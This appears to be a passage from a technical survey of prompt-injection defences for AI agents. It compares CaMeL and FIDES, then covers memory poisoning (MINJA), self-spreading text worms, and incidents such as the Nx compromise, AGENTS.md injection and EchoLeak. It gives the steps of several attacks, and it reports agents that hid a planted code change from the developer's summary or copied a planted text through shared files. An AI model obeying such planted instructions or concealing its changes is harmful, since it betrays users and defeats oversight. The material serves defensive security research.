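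The dual-LLM pattern does not protect the arguments of a tool call. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address, and the agent then follows a correct plan but sends the document to the attacker. DeepMind's researchers pointed out this flaw, and the labels and policies in the last two steps are meant to fix it. Because the address comes from the notes, it carries their label, and a policy can block anything from being sent to it.

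### FIDES: hiding only what is untrusted

Microsoft's FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model can still decide on its next step as it goes. Each message and value has a label in two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When the program combines two values, the result is untrusted if either of them was, and

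readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read x, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read y, only Ben and Carla may read a text made from both.

After each tool call, the program compares the labels on the result with the label of the context window. Trusted parts go into the context as usual. The program stores untrusted parts in a separate memory, and the model sees only a name such as "#read_emails_0". The model can do three things with that name:

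- It can pass the name to another tool, which receives the contents.
- It can ask an isolated model without tools to extract or summarise something. The answer goes into a new variable.
- It can inspect the variable, which puts the contents into the context window. From then on, the program labels everything the model produces as untrusted.

FIDES then applies two kinds of policy. For a consequential action, both the decision to call the tool and all of the call's arguments must be trusted. For a call that sends information out, everyone who will receive the information must be allowed to read it. Companies can loosen the first policy for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting untrusted message text.

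### One email goes out and another doesn't

Suppose an employee asks the Berlin agent to find a hotel near the conference and email a summary to the company's travel desk. The blog post claims that guests get the corporate discount if they send their passport details to an address in the post. The company has set two rules for its email tool. The recipient must come from a trusted source, and every recipient must have permission to read the text.

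| | Summary to the travel desk | Passport details to the address in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | From the company directory: trusted | Extracted from the post: untrusted |
| Text | Summary of the post: untrusted, anyone may read it | From the personnel file: trusted, only the employee and the travel desk may read it |
| Is the recipient trusted? | Yes | No |
| May every recipient read the text? | Yes | No |
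| Result | The program sends it | The program blocks it or asks the employee |

Both calls use the same tool and the same credentials. An agent limited only by the usual permission to send email would have sent both. FIDES's stricter policy, which requires every argument to be trusted, would have blocked both, because the summary comes from a web page.

In CaMeL, the second email would rarely reach the check, because the plan wouldn't contain it. The check matters when the employee has asked the agent to write to an address on the page. Its outcome depends on the labels, so rewording the post doesn't help an attacker.

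### Security and completed tasks

CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to the summary of the CaMeL paper in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026). *SecureClaw* (2026) later ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter and recorded no successes in 629 attacks, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw itself, a rival system that keeps the step-by-step loop, completed 59. Its attack success rate was low but higher than CaMeL's.

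The two sets of tests gave similar results on security but very different results on usefulness. SecureClaw's developers were comparing CaMeL with their own product, and an adapter can introduce failures. But CaMeL does depend heavily on its setting. Its privileged model has to write code that reads a tool's result before seeing any result, so someone must document the exact format each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's own tests also needed this documentation. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences, because a program is longer than an ordinary request for one tool.

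Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack text. After they corrected cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies, 21 against FIDES without policies, and none against either agent when both used the same policies. The advantage of FIDES is that the agent can still do more work under those policies. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

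| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent under the same policies. An unprotected agent completed about 84%. Part of this gap arose because the model handled variables poorly. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

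The zero in the security results is also partly due to the test set-up. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

### Successors in 2026

CaMeL reduces the performance of newer models less. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it in October 2026 on a benchmark of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Compared with no protection, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

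The same researchers found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants over Slack. Text planted in the applicant database contained an instruction to send a copy to an outside email address. The first two agents treated this text as data. But the coordinating agent then put its summary, which included the planted text, into the instructions for the messaging agent, which treats its instructions as trusted. The messaging agent's privileged model processed the planted text as part of the request and added the email to its plan.

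Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The extra separation lowered the two strongest models' performance on the professional tasks by less than one further percentage point. These attacks used fixed texts, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection, so the percentages are weak evidence of what CaMeL adds for the newest models. The adaptive attacks on models are a better argument for CaMeL.

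*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps every route that execution could take and tests each one against rules. One rule forbids transferring money if the recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. Rules can also govern the order of steps, so a company could require approval before every deposit. CaMeL on its own would detect a missing approval only when it reached the deposit, after completing all the earlier steps. CaMeLoT returns the faulty route to the privileged model, which can then repair the plan. Because the checker assumes that a loop might run any number of times, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

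CaMeL and FIDES both treat tool descriptions as trusted. The malicious text in the WhatsApp attack was in a tool's description, so either design would have passed it straight to the model that writes the plan. Companies that adopt either design therefore still need to pin and review descriptions.

### When the next step depends on the page

Some tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on untrusted text. An employee may ask it to pay the invoice in a file, or to install a program by following its README. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the tools return. It did for 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the chat tasks, but for only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. Many banking tasks failed under FIDES because they told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the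 policies were meant to block.

FIDES can make some of these tasks possible again by limiting how much information the untrusted text can convey. An example is the request, "If one of these emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar."

1. The isolated model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no.
2. The planning model sees the answer, which carries a single bit of information.
3. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and the participants into a variable.
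4. The program passes that variable to the calendar tool.

An attacker can still create a false meeting, but can't turn the task into a bank transfer. A policy that accepts yes-or-no answers should also count them, because twenty can pick out one of about a million options.

CaMeL can do something similar by writing both outcomes into the plan. Untrusted text may then determine which branch runs (Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering), but it can't add a branch, so the damage is limited to the worst branch the privileged model wrote. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), this guarantee holds only if the quarantined model can't control any part of the plan itself.

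When an agent reads an invoice or a README, no short list of branches covers everything the text might legitimately require. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* calls this the deepest open problem in the field, since nobody has a principled account of which tasks of this kind can be made secure. The usual answer is to ask the user, which leads back to approval fatigue. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, instead recommends designs that constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A company can accept that restriction for a travel agent, but the same restriction rules out much of what people buy a general coding agent to do.

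### Rules and labels that people have to get right

The interpreter enforces its policy even if the policy is bad. The CaMeL paper lists writing and maintaining policies among the system's main limitations, and Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, admits he has trouble with such rules. Tymshare had the same difficulty with file permissions. Every new exception opened a hole in some program that had been secure, and every new restriction broke a legitimate program. By Hardy's last count, the condition for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

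Tools that can perform many different actions are especially hard to write rules for. *INFUSE* tested a simplified gate, based on CaMeL's principle, for agents that work through the command line, and it left the attack success rate roughly unchanged. The paper also tested Progent, a system of programmable permissions for tool calls, which lowered task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations of the two defenses. A likely reason for the results is that a single shell tool can read, delete, install and send, so a useful rule has to interpret the command inside the call. Separate tools for each of these actions would be easier to control.

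Labels can be wrong too. FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) labels each field of each tool's result separately and requires values such as a recipient or an amount to come from trusted fields. Someone has to decide whether to trust each field. In the Berlin case, the room price arrives through a booking service that the company trusts, but the hotel typed it in.

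Labels also miss information that an action reveals just by happening. If the agent writes to a hotel about step-free access only when an employee's medical file mentions a wheelchair, the hotel learns something from the file even if the message copies nothing from it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels don't protect every plan if they follow data but not the choices made because of that data. CaMeL's strict mode labels those choices as well. Costa and colleagues decided against full protection in FIDES because it would forbid nearly every public action after the agent had read something private.

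### False data inside a permitted action

The permitted email to the travel desk may repeat a lie from the post, such as a false report that the conference hotel has closed. This breaks no rule, because the agent called the right tool with a trusted recipient and disclosed nothing. The quarantined model is as open to manipulation as any other, and Costa and colleagues note that a planted email could make it return an empty summary. CaMeL's designers state explicitly that they do not try to prevent attacks of this kind, in which misleading input text leads to misleading output text.

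A company could also require the hotel's name to come from a trusted source, but it would then have to supply a list of hotels in advance, and the agent's web search would serve little purpose. When an agent's job is to find information, information-flow control limits the actions a false page can trigger, but checking the page's claims is a separate task.

### Following taint through a model's reasoning

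Yang and colleagues' zero-trust design also relies on labels, which mark retrieved text as tainted and keep it from triggering sensitive actions. CaMeL and FIDES had already implemented that rule in working systems in 2025. The survey adds a requirement that the program track the taint through the model's chain of reasoning to identify which conclusions rest on untrusted text. Yang and colleagues recognise that a model can lose a label by paraphrasing, and propose a cryptographic ledger to preserve the record of where data came from.

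FIDES assumes that anything in the context window may have influenced anything in the model's output, so it labels the whole output accordingly. Paraphrasing can't remove the label because the program stores it outside the text. The disadvantage is that a single untrusted message taints everything after it, which is why the ordinary agent with policies completed only 20% of chat tasks. CaMeL and FIDES avoid most of that loss by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model.

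Finer tracking would still be useful because it would let an agent read a blog post and then email the travel desk on the employee's instructions, without the program treating the email as influenced by the post. Costa and colleagues describe one method that looks for the messages that influenced an output, then generates the output again from those messages alone. The new output can't depend on text that the model didn't receive, so the narrower label is justified. A second method estimates influence from the model's internal attention or uses another model to judge it. An estimate can be wrong, and an attacker can search for text that makes it wrong. A ledger wouldn't show which text influenced the output, because it records only what entered the context window.

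The survey's other safeguard, a supervising model that reviews each call, has a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the same injection can manipulate a supervisor that reads the same tainted context.

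## Agent outputs that come back as inputs

Suppose the Berlin agent finishes its booking and saves a note saying that guests get the corporate discount if they send their passport details to the address on the blog. A month later, another employee asks for a hotel. The program retrieves the note, which puts the blogger's claim back in the context window even though nobody has visited the blog again.

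An agent reads and writes during the same run, often in the same places, so its output can become an input without anyone releasing it. A resolved build normally has no such loop. The package manager reads files that already exist, and the finished program doesn't change the lockfile it was built from. Developers who use that program to build something else start a new build, and they can inspect the program first.

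Yang and colleagues call this a "viral agent loop" and give a condition for it, here in slightly simplified notation:

Invoke(A, P) writes Δ, and Retrieve(B) includes Δ, and Δ contains P.

Agent A processes the attacker's text P, and its action leaves something (Δ) in the environment. Agent B later retrieves Δ, which still contains P. B can also be A itself in a later session.

This condition describes only one step. For P to spread further, B must also act on it and write it somewhere a third agent reads. The condition is also too strict, because it requires a copy of P. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that a text can keep spreading after agents have reworded it and much of its original message is gone.

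### An agent that reads its own notes

In the shortest loop, an agent reads what it wrote earlier. Its notes and records of its past tasks are stored in a file or database. In a later session, the program either loads the whole file automatically or searches for the entries most similar to the new request.

Text that reaches an agent as tool output, the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy, can return with the rank of a user's request if the agent saves it. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, examined three open-source agent frameworks and found 31 files or stores that an agent could write to and that the program would later load. Text from 26 of them, including a task list that the agent checks on a schedule, came back in the user's part of the conversation. Models followed planted text more often in the user's part than in the developer's instructions, although Zha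 and Wang describe the rates only as "high" and "lower". They attribute the difference partly to training that teaches models to treat the user's words as direct commands.

### MINJA: poisoning memory by asking questions

AgentPoison, the attack with a trigger phrase, requires the attacker to add records directly to the agent's store. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attack, MINJA, can be carried out by an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the replies. The agent keeps one memory for all its users, and the attacker wants the agent to confuse one thing with another, such as patient A with patient B.

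1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now saved under patient B, so the agent should look up B.
2. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and looks up B. The program saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter version of the claim. The agent retrieves its earlier records as examples and reasons in the same way with less prompting.
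4. After several rounds, the attacker asks the plain question without any claim, and the agent still looks up B. The stored record now pairs an innocent question with harmful reasoning.
5. When somebody else asks about patient A, this record is a close match, and the agent follows its example.

The researchers tested this on three agents, with nine pairs of terms in each setting.

| Task | Model | Attacker's queries that stored a harmful record | Later requests misdirected |
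|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, patient swapped | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, medicine swapped | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, product swapped | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, product swapped | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, answer changed | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, answer changed | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

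The attack's average success rate was 98.2% for storing a record and 76.8% for misdirecting a later request. Requests unrelated to the attack mostly worked as before, so other users would have noticed little.

The tests used small memories, which began empty or with four records and then received 30 to 50 ordinary requests, none about the attacker's chosen term. When the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, the success rate of the patient-swapping attack fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, while the rates for the medicine and shopping attacks stayed above 80%. A hospital's system would hold thousands of records, including genuine ones about patient A, and these might protect it better.

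MINJA also depends on users sharing a memory. Dong and colleagues argue that many agent frameworks share memory between users, and that an attacker could hijack an account where they don't. But hijacking an account is much harder than asking questions, so giving each user a separate memory removes most of the threat from MINJA. Separate memories don't help when a user's own agent reads a poisoned page and saves notes from it. Zha and Wang's attack works this way, starting from a single message in a chat channel the agent follows. Research teams have continued to find such flaws, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that appeared within about ten days in July.

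### Checking, expiring and undoing what an agent saves

Dong and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could catch malicious queries by inspecting each request before the program stored anything. When they told it exactly what to look for, it flagged 131 of 135 malicious queries in the test with swapped patients, but the same instruction caught none of the 135 in the shopping test. A general instruction to flag anything risky caught 53 of the shopping queries and 123 of the patient queries, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless patient queries. Comparing embeddings didn't work either, because the malicious records lay among the genuine ones.

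Zha and Wang instead restrict what the agent may write and reload. Their design, RTW-A, seals the files that hold the agent's standing instructions, so the agent can't edit them. Long-term memory accepts only entries in a fixed format, not free prose. For the Berlin agent, the format might have fields for a hotel's name, price and date, which would leave no room for a sentence about passports but would still let in a false price. The program also labels any file that the agent writes after reading untrusted text, and won't load that file while the agent has permission to do anything risky.

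Zha and Wang prove that under these rules no attacker's text can pass from a saved file into the context window and on to a high-risk action. They assume that the program controls every read and never loses a label. An agent that has read anything untrusted may not send messages or write to trusted memory until some outside procedure clears it. They report that ordinary work continued on the one framework where they tested the design. But the Berlin agent reads the web and then emails the travel desk, so it would need clearance on every trip.

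Expiry, which deletes old entries or ranks them lower, limits how long a poisoned entry can do harm. It doesn't prevent the harm, because an attacker can plant the entry just before the victim's request, as Dong and colleagues point out. Expiry also removes useful entries.

Rollback means restoring the memory to a version from before the poisoned write. Somebody first has to notice the problem and work out when it began. If the company finds the passport note after six weeks, restoring the whole memory would also erase six weeks of good notes. The program can delete entries selectively if each one records the session and sources behind it. Neither method can recall an email the agent has already sent or remove a copy another agent has stored.

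### Agents that share a repository or wiki

Agents that write to the same wiki or code repository can pass text to each other without exchanging messages. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration of this that targeted AI coding assistants. AgentHopper used git repositories, the version-controlled folders where programmers keep their projects, to preserve planted instructions and spread them to further victims.

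Papadopoulos and colleagues saw similar behaviour in teams of six coding agents that shared one folder. They gave one agent a text that promoted AI supremacy and told it to convert the others. In some runs with Gemini 3 Flash, agents that had started with ordinary instructions wrote programs to copy the text into every file in the folder and edited a start-up file so that the text would reappear. Openly harmful actions were rarer. In 1 of 20 runs, agents probed the cloud service that hosted their test environment.

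Changes are easier to undo in a git repository than in most agent memories, because git keeps every earlier version and records which account made each change. But if a coding assistant made the change, git records the developer's account, not the web page that led the assistant to make it.

### Agents that message one another

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one out of text and called it Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. They tested it on their own email assistant, which stores a user's mail and retrieves related messages when it drafts a reply.

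1. The attacker sends an email with instructions to repeat those instructions in any reply and to add private details from the user's other mail.
2. The assistant stores the email.
3. When somebody else writes to the user, the assistant retrieves the attacker's email as background. Its reply contains both the instructions and the private details.
4. The recipient's assistant stores this reply and becomes the next carrier.

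The worm embarrasses its victims by sending their private details to whoever was due a reply, but the attacker doesn't receive them.

The first tests used GPT-4 and Gemini Pro with 50 real emails from one researcher's account. When the assistant retrieved 5 to 15 emails per reply, Gemini always followed the attacker's instructions, but the assistant retrieved the attacker's email only 5% to 10% of the time. When it retrieved 35 to 50, it included the attacker's email 65% to 100% of the time, but Gemini followed the instructions in at most 30% of cases. The worm spread best when the number of emails retrieved was between these two ranges.

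In a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the publicly available emails of 20 Enron employees. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails, about one in five replies carried the worm onward. In a second test, they passed the worm through simulated chains of 20 mailboxes. More than 90% of the copies still worked up to the 11th mailbox, and 40% to 80% still worked at the 20th. This test assumed that each assistant had retrieved the worm. It also left out the users, who might have noticed a list of private details in a draft.

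*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied agents that work in sequence, each passing its output to the next. The first agent read a web page, PDF or email containing text planted by an attacker, which told every agent to copy it into its output. To steal data, the attacker needed the text to reach one agent that could open a file of personal records and another that could write code to send them out. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, text without the copying instruction often failed to spread past the second agent. Text with the instruction spread further, but its success rate was about 20% lower than when all the agents shared the full history. The attack was more dangerous with GPT-4o than with the weaker GPT-3.5, because GPT-4o copied the text more accurately.

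Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. Each agent had its own memory, and the program retrieved three entries at a time from it based on their relevance, age and importance. One agent began with the planted text as its instructions. The text reached every agent by turn 4.7 in a 10-agent town and by turn 6.3 in a 20-agent town.

This spread depended on one sentence in the text, which instructed any model rating memories to give this one a 10. GPT-4o did so. Without that sentence, it rated the same text 1.94, and the spread died out after three turns. Retrieving an entry also reset its age, so a high importance score could keep the planted text from fading. It is therefore safer to expire entries based on the date they were written than on a score they can influence.

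Current models differ in how readily such text spreads among them. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' teams of coding agents, the text about AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A harmless enthusiasm for whales did spread among the Haiku agents. As in the injection tests with harmless goals, a model's refusal of harmful text is weak evidence that it would ignore harmless text.

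In a second experiment, agents met briefly in pairs and lost their context afterwards, so a text could survive only in files. Some texts kept their message and their ability to spread through ten hops, mainly because they included instructions to copy them word for word. Others changed, including one that first promoted American dominance and ended up explaining that agents depend on Linux computers.

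Zha and Wang's worm travelled three hops, both within each framework and between frameworks, using test accounts on messaging services. Nobody had to act after the first message. The worm succeeded every time with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both are older models, and Zha and Wang have deferred tests on other models to a later version of the paper.

### When a text spreads and when it dies out

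Whether a text spreads depends on how many new carriers each carrier produces on average. Call this number R:

R = readers × chance of retrieving the text × chance of following it × chance of writing it onward.

Suppose 20 agents can read what a carrier writes. Half of them retrieve the text, a fifth of those follow it, and 40% of those write it somewhere others will read. Then

R = 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

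Each generation of carriers is smaller than the last, and the spread dies out after about five carriers in total, counting the first (1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5). If the chance of following the text rises from 0.2 to 0.3, R becomes 1.2 and the number of carriers grows. The tenth generation after the first carrier would have about six carriers on average (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). Even then, if the 20 readers act independently, a spread from one carrier has about a two-in-three chance of dying out by luck.

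Papadopoulos and colleagues state the same threshold differently. If each contact passes the text on with probability p, the text tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/p others. In the example, p is 0.04 at first and 0.06 after the change, so the threshold drops from 25 readers to about 17.

The factors multiply, so halving any of them halves R. A defence too weak to protect one agent reliably may still stop a worm.

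| Factor | Value in the example | What lowers it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 20 | Separate memories for each user; fewer links between agents | In Papadopoulos and colleagues' teams, few agents adopted a text when its first carrier could reach only one other agent |
| Retrieving | 0.5 | Expiry; storing mail only from known senders; importance scores that the text can't influence | In Lee and Tiwari's town, the spread ended after three turns without an inflated score |
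| Following | 0.2 or 0.3 | Training; warnings; labels on messages from other agents | A brief warning gave near-total immunity in Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests; labels alone lowered success by only 5% in Lee and Tiwari's |
| Writing onward | 0.4 | Limits on tools that write or send; filters for copied text | With messaging disabled, Zha and Wang's worm stayed in the first agent's files |

Labels worked much better when combined with an instruction never to modify the user's instructions, reducing the attack success rate to 3%. However, Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones might get past these defences.

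Cohen and colleagues' filter compares each draft with the emails that went into it and warns the user if the two are too similar. It caught every copy of the worm and raised a false alarm for 1.5% of ordinary emails. It was less accurate on a different collection of emails, and the researchers didn't test it against an attacker trying to evade it. Text that agents reword at each step would be harder for such a filter to recognise.

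The example probably overstates how often the best current models would follow the text. In the browser tests, original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. If agents followed the text 2% of the time, R in the example would be 0.08, and a carrier would need more than 250 readers for the text to spread. Adapted injections succeeded far more often, but the attacker revised them after watching a particular agent fail, whereas a worm has to work on agents its author has never seen.

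The formula also assumes that every carrier reaches new readers. A text that spreads successfully soon runs out of new readers in a team of six agents, but it might not on a public network.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The worms described here ran in test systems. Cohen and colleagues attacked only an assistant they had written, to avoid releasing a worm, and Zha and Wang used their own accounts. *The Promptware Kill Chain* counts only three AI worms in its comparison of attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a different kind in a contained network. That worm carries a language model and uses it to work out how to break into each new machine. Morris II doesn't need to break in because the assistants send it themselves.

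The conditions for spread exist in public systems. Zha and Wang describe the frameworks they attacked as production software, and Papadopoulos and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network that connected tens of thousands of AI agents at its peak. The invented react-codeshift command shows that a mistake in one agent's output can spread widely, but it wasn't a worm, because it contained no instruction for agents to copy it.

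The lack of known outbreaks is better evidence against large ones than against small ones. With R at 0.8, a worm would reach about five agents, and each case could be mistaken for an ordinary injection. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the present risk to be "real but currently limited", because their texts took some effort to construct, often failed on other models and were easy to defend against. A mixture of models slows a worm down because its text may fail on some of them, but a company that runs hundreds of copies of one agent on one model doesn't have that protection.

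## What recorded incidents and disclosed flaws show

If run-time retrieval and tool use have changed what attackers do, records of attacks should show it. The best-known cases of 2025 and 2026 include thefts from real developers and demonstrations that researchers ran on their own accounts. The cases also differ in whether the malicious code or text reached the agent before release, at installation, through an update or during a run.

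### Hostile releases, servers and skills

In July 2025, someone used an access token with too many permissions to add a prompt to Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, in its extension for the editor VS Code. Amazon then released the altered extension as an official version. The prompt instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error kept the prompt from running and that no customer lost anything. A token with fewer permissions or a review of the change would have stopped the attack, but a signature would not have protected users, because the release came from Amazon.

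An update made postmark-mcp malicious. This npm package was a server that let agents send email through the Postmark service, and an impostor had built it from the code in Postmark's official repository. Koi Security found that 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, also dates the malicious code to that version.

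ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to September 15, 2025 and the malicious version to September 17, so all 15 clean versions came out within two days. That leaves little time for the tool to have become part of developers' daily work, as Koi describes. Koi estimated from download counts that between 3,000 and 15,000 emails may have leaked, but Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* notes that the true number is unknown and may be smaller.

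Pinning an earlier version would have kept the extra line out until someone reviewed the update. Information-flow control systems such as CaMeL or FIDES would have allowed the call, because the agent called the intended tool with the recipient the user wanted, and the tool's own code added the attacker afterwards.

Malicious skills, like the 627 that Zhao and colleagues confirmed on ClawHub, usually enter at installation. In the ClawHavoc campaign, which came to light in early 2026, attackers published hundreds of skills with instructions to install a "prerequisite" that was password-stealing malware. These were real attacks, but the number of listings doesn't show how many people ran the skills. Scanning skills before publication and having people review the flagged ones would catch many malicious skills.

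### Compromised packages that make use of an agent

In August 2025 attackers stole a publishing token for Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, and released malicious versions on npm. The versions stayed online for about five hours. Their installation script searched the computer for keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for command-line AI assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, started them with their permission prompts switched off, and asked them in plain English to list files that might hold secrets. The script then uploaded what it collected to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. Investigators found more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens in the leaked data.

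This was an ordinary package compromise that standard checks would have stopped. A lockfile from before the attack would have kept out the malicious versions, and npm's current default of blocking installation scripts would have kept the malicious script from running. The attackers used the assistants as a flexible search tool that they didn't have to write. The assistants probably added less to the theft than the headlines suggested, because the script could take many of the tokens without them.

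A compromised package can also give an agent standing orders. AGENTS.md is a file of project instructions that Codex and several other coding agents read and treat as trusted. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security team wrote a malicious library for the programming language Go:

1. A developer asks Codex to change the greeting in a small program that uses the library.
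2. During the build, the library looks for a setting that shows it is running inside Codex. In an ordinary development environment it does nothing unusual.
3. If it finds the setting, the library writes an AGENTS.md file. The file orders the agent to insert a five-minute pause into the program and to keep quiet about it.
4. Codex inserts the pause, along with a comment asking any AI that summarises the change not to mention it.
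5. The summary that the developer sees leaves the pause out.

NVIDIA reported this attack to OpenAI in July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack added little to what a malicious dependency can already do, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls that a fair assessment. It is fair for this program, because the library is part of the finished application and could have paused it without Codex's help. The assessment is less convincing for a package that developers use only for testing. That package never reaches customers, but an agent influenced by it can write code that does, and that code appears as the developer's own change.

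NVIDIA recommends pinning exact versions, restricting what agents may write to their configuration files, and raising an alert when those files change unexpectedly. It also recommends two of its own products, a scanner and a set of filters.

Configuration files planted by a malicious package can remain after the package is removed. Callahan's *The Config File Your Agent Loads Automatically Is the Next Attack Surface* describes a worm called Miasma that planted five files for four different coding agents. The files take effect before the agent starts processing the user's request, so defences in the prompt cannot stop them. If such a file contains a start-up command, the command stays on the disk after the developer removes the bad package and clears npm's cache, and runs again the next time someone opens the folder. Cleaning up after a package compromise therefore has to include the agents'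 settings.

A copied repository can carry an attack, just as a package can. In April 2026 the security company Field Effect caught a coding agent downloading and running AMOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords, according to FixVibeCode's *Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It*. A developer had copied a repository that looked legitimate, and its configuration prompted the agent to fetch the file. The program stole credentials less than two minutes after the first download. This second-hand account is one of the few in which a coding agent seems to have followed an attacker's text and done real damage.

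### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that a coding agent on a customer's computer had tried to install function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where someone had started the agent. According to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, the 13 KB file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and presented the installation near the end as a preparatory step. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran.

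Nobody knows how the file got there, but it may have come from a web page. According to the report's subtitle, attackers are dropping such files "From the Web", and Forever showed that a web page can save a file with a chosen name and contents into that folder without the user clicking anything.

Forever then tried the attack. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts and Claude Code ran it in about half, according to rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder. All these figures come from Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is also an advertisement, as KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out.

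A conventional check against a list of known malware stopped the attack. The instruction was new, but the package it named was on the list. The check would not have helped during the roughly two years when the campaign that included this package went unnoticed.

OpenAI and Anthropic could make their agents safer, though Forever argues that the companies have nothing to patch because the agents behaved as designed. Windows and macOS let browsers label the files they download, and an agent program could ask the user before loading instructions from a labeled file. Starting agents only in project folders would also help, and is free.

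### Text that arrives during a run

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, let an attacker steal internal data by sending an employee an email. Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents. The email contained instructions for Copilot, but Microsoft's prompt-injection filter missed them because they seemed to address the human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email, followed the instructions and put internal data into the address of an image. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers.

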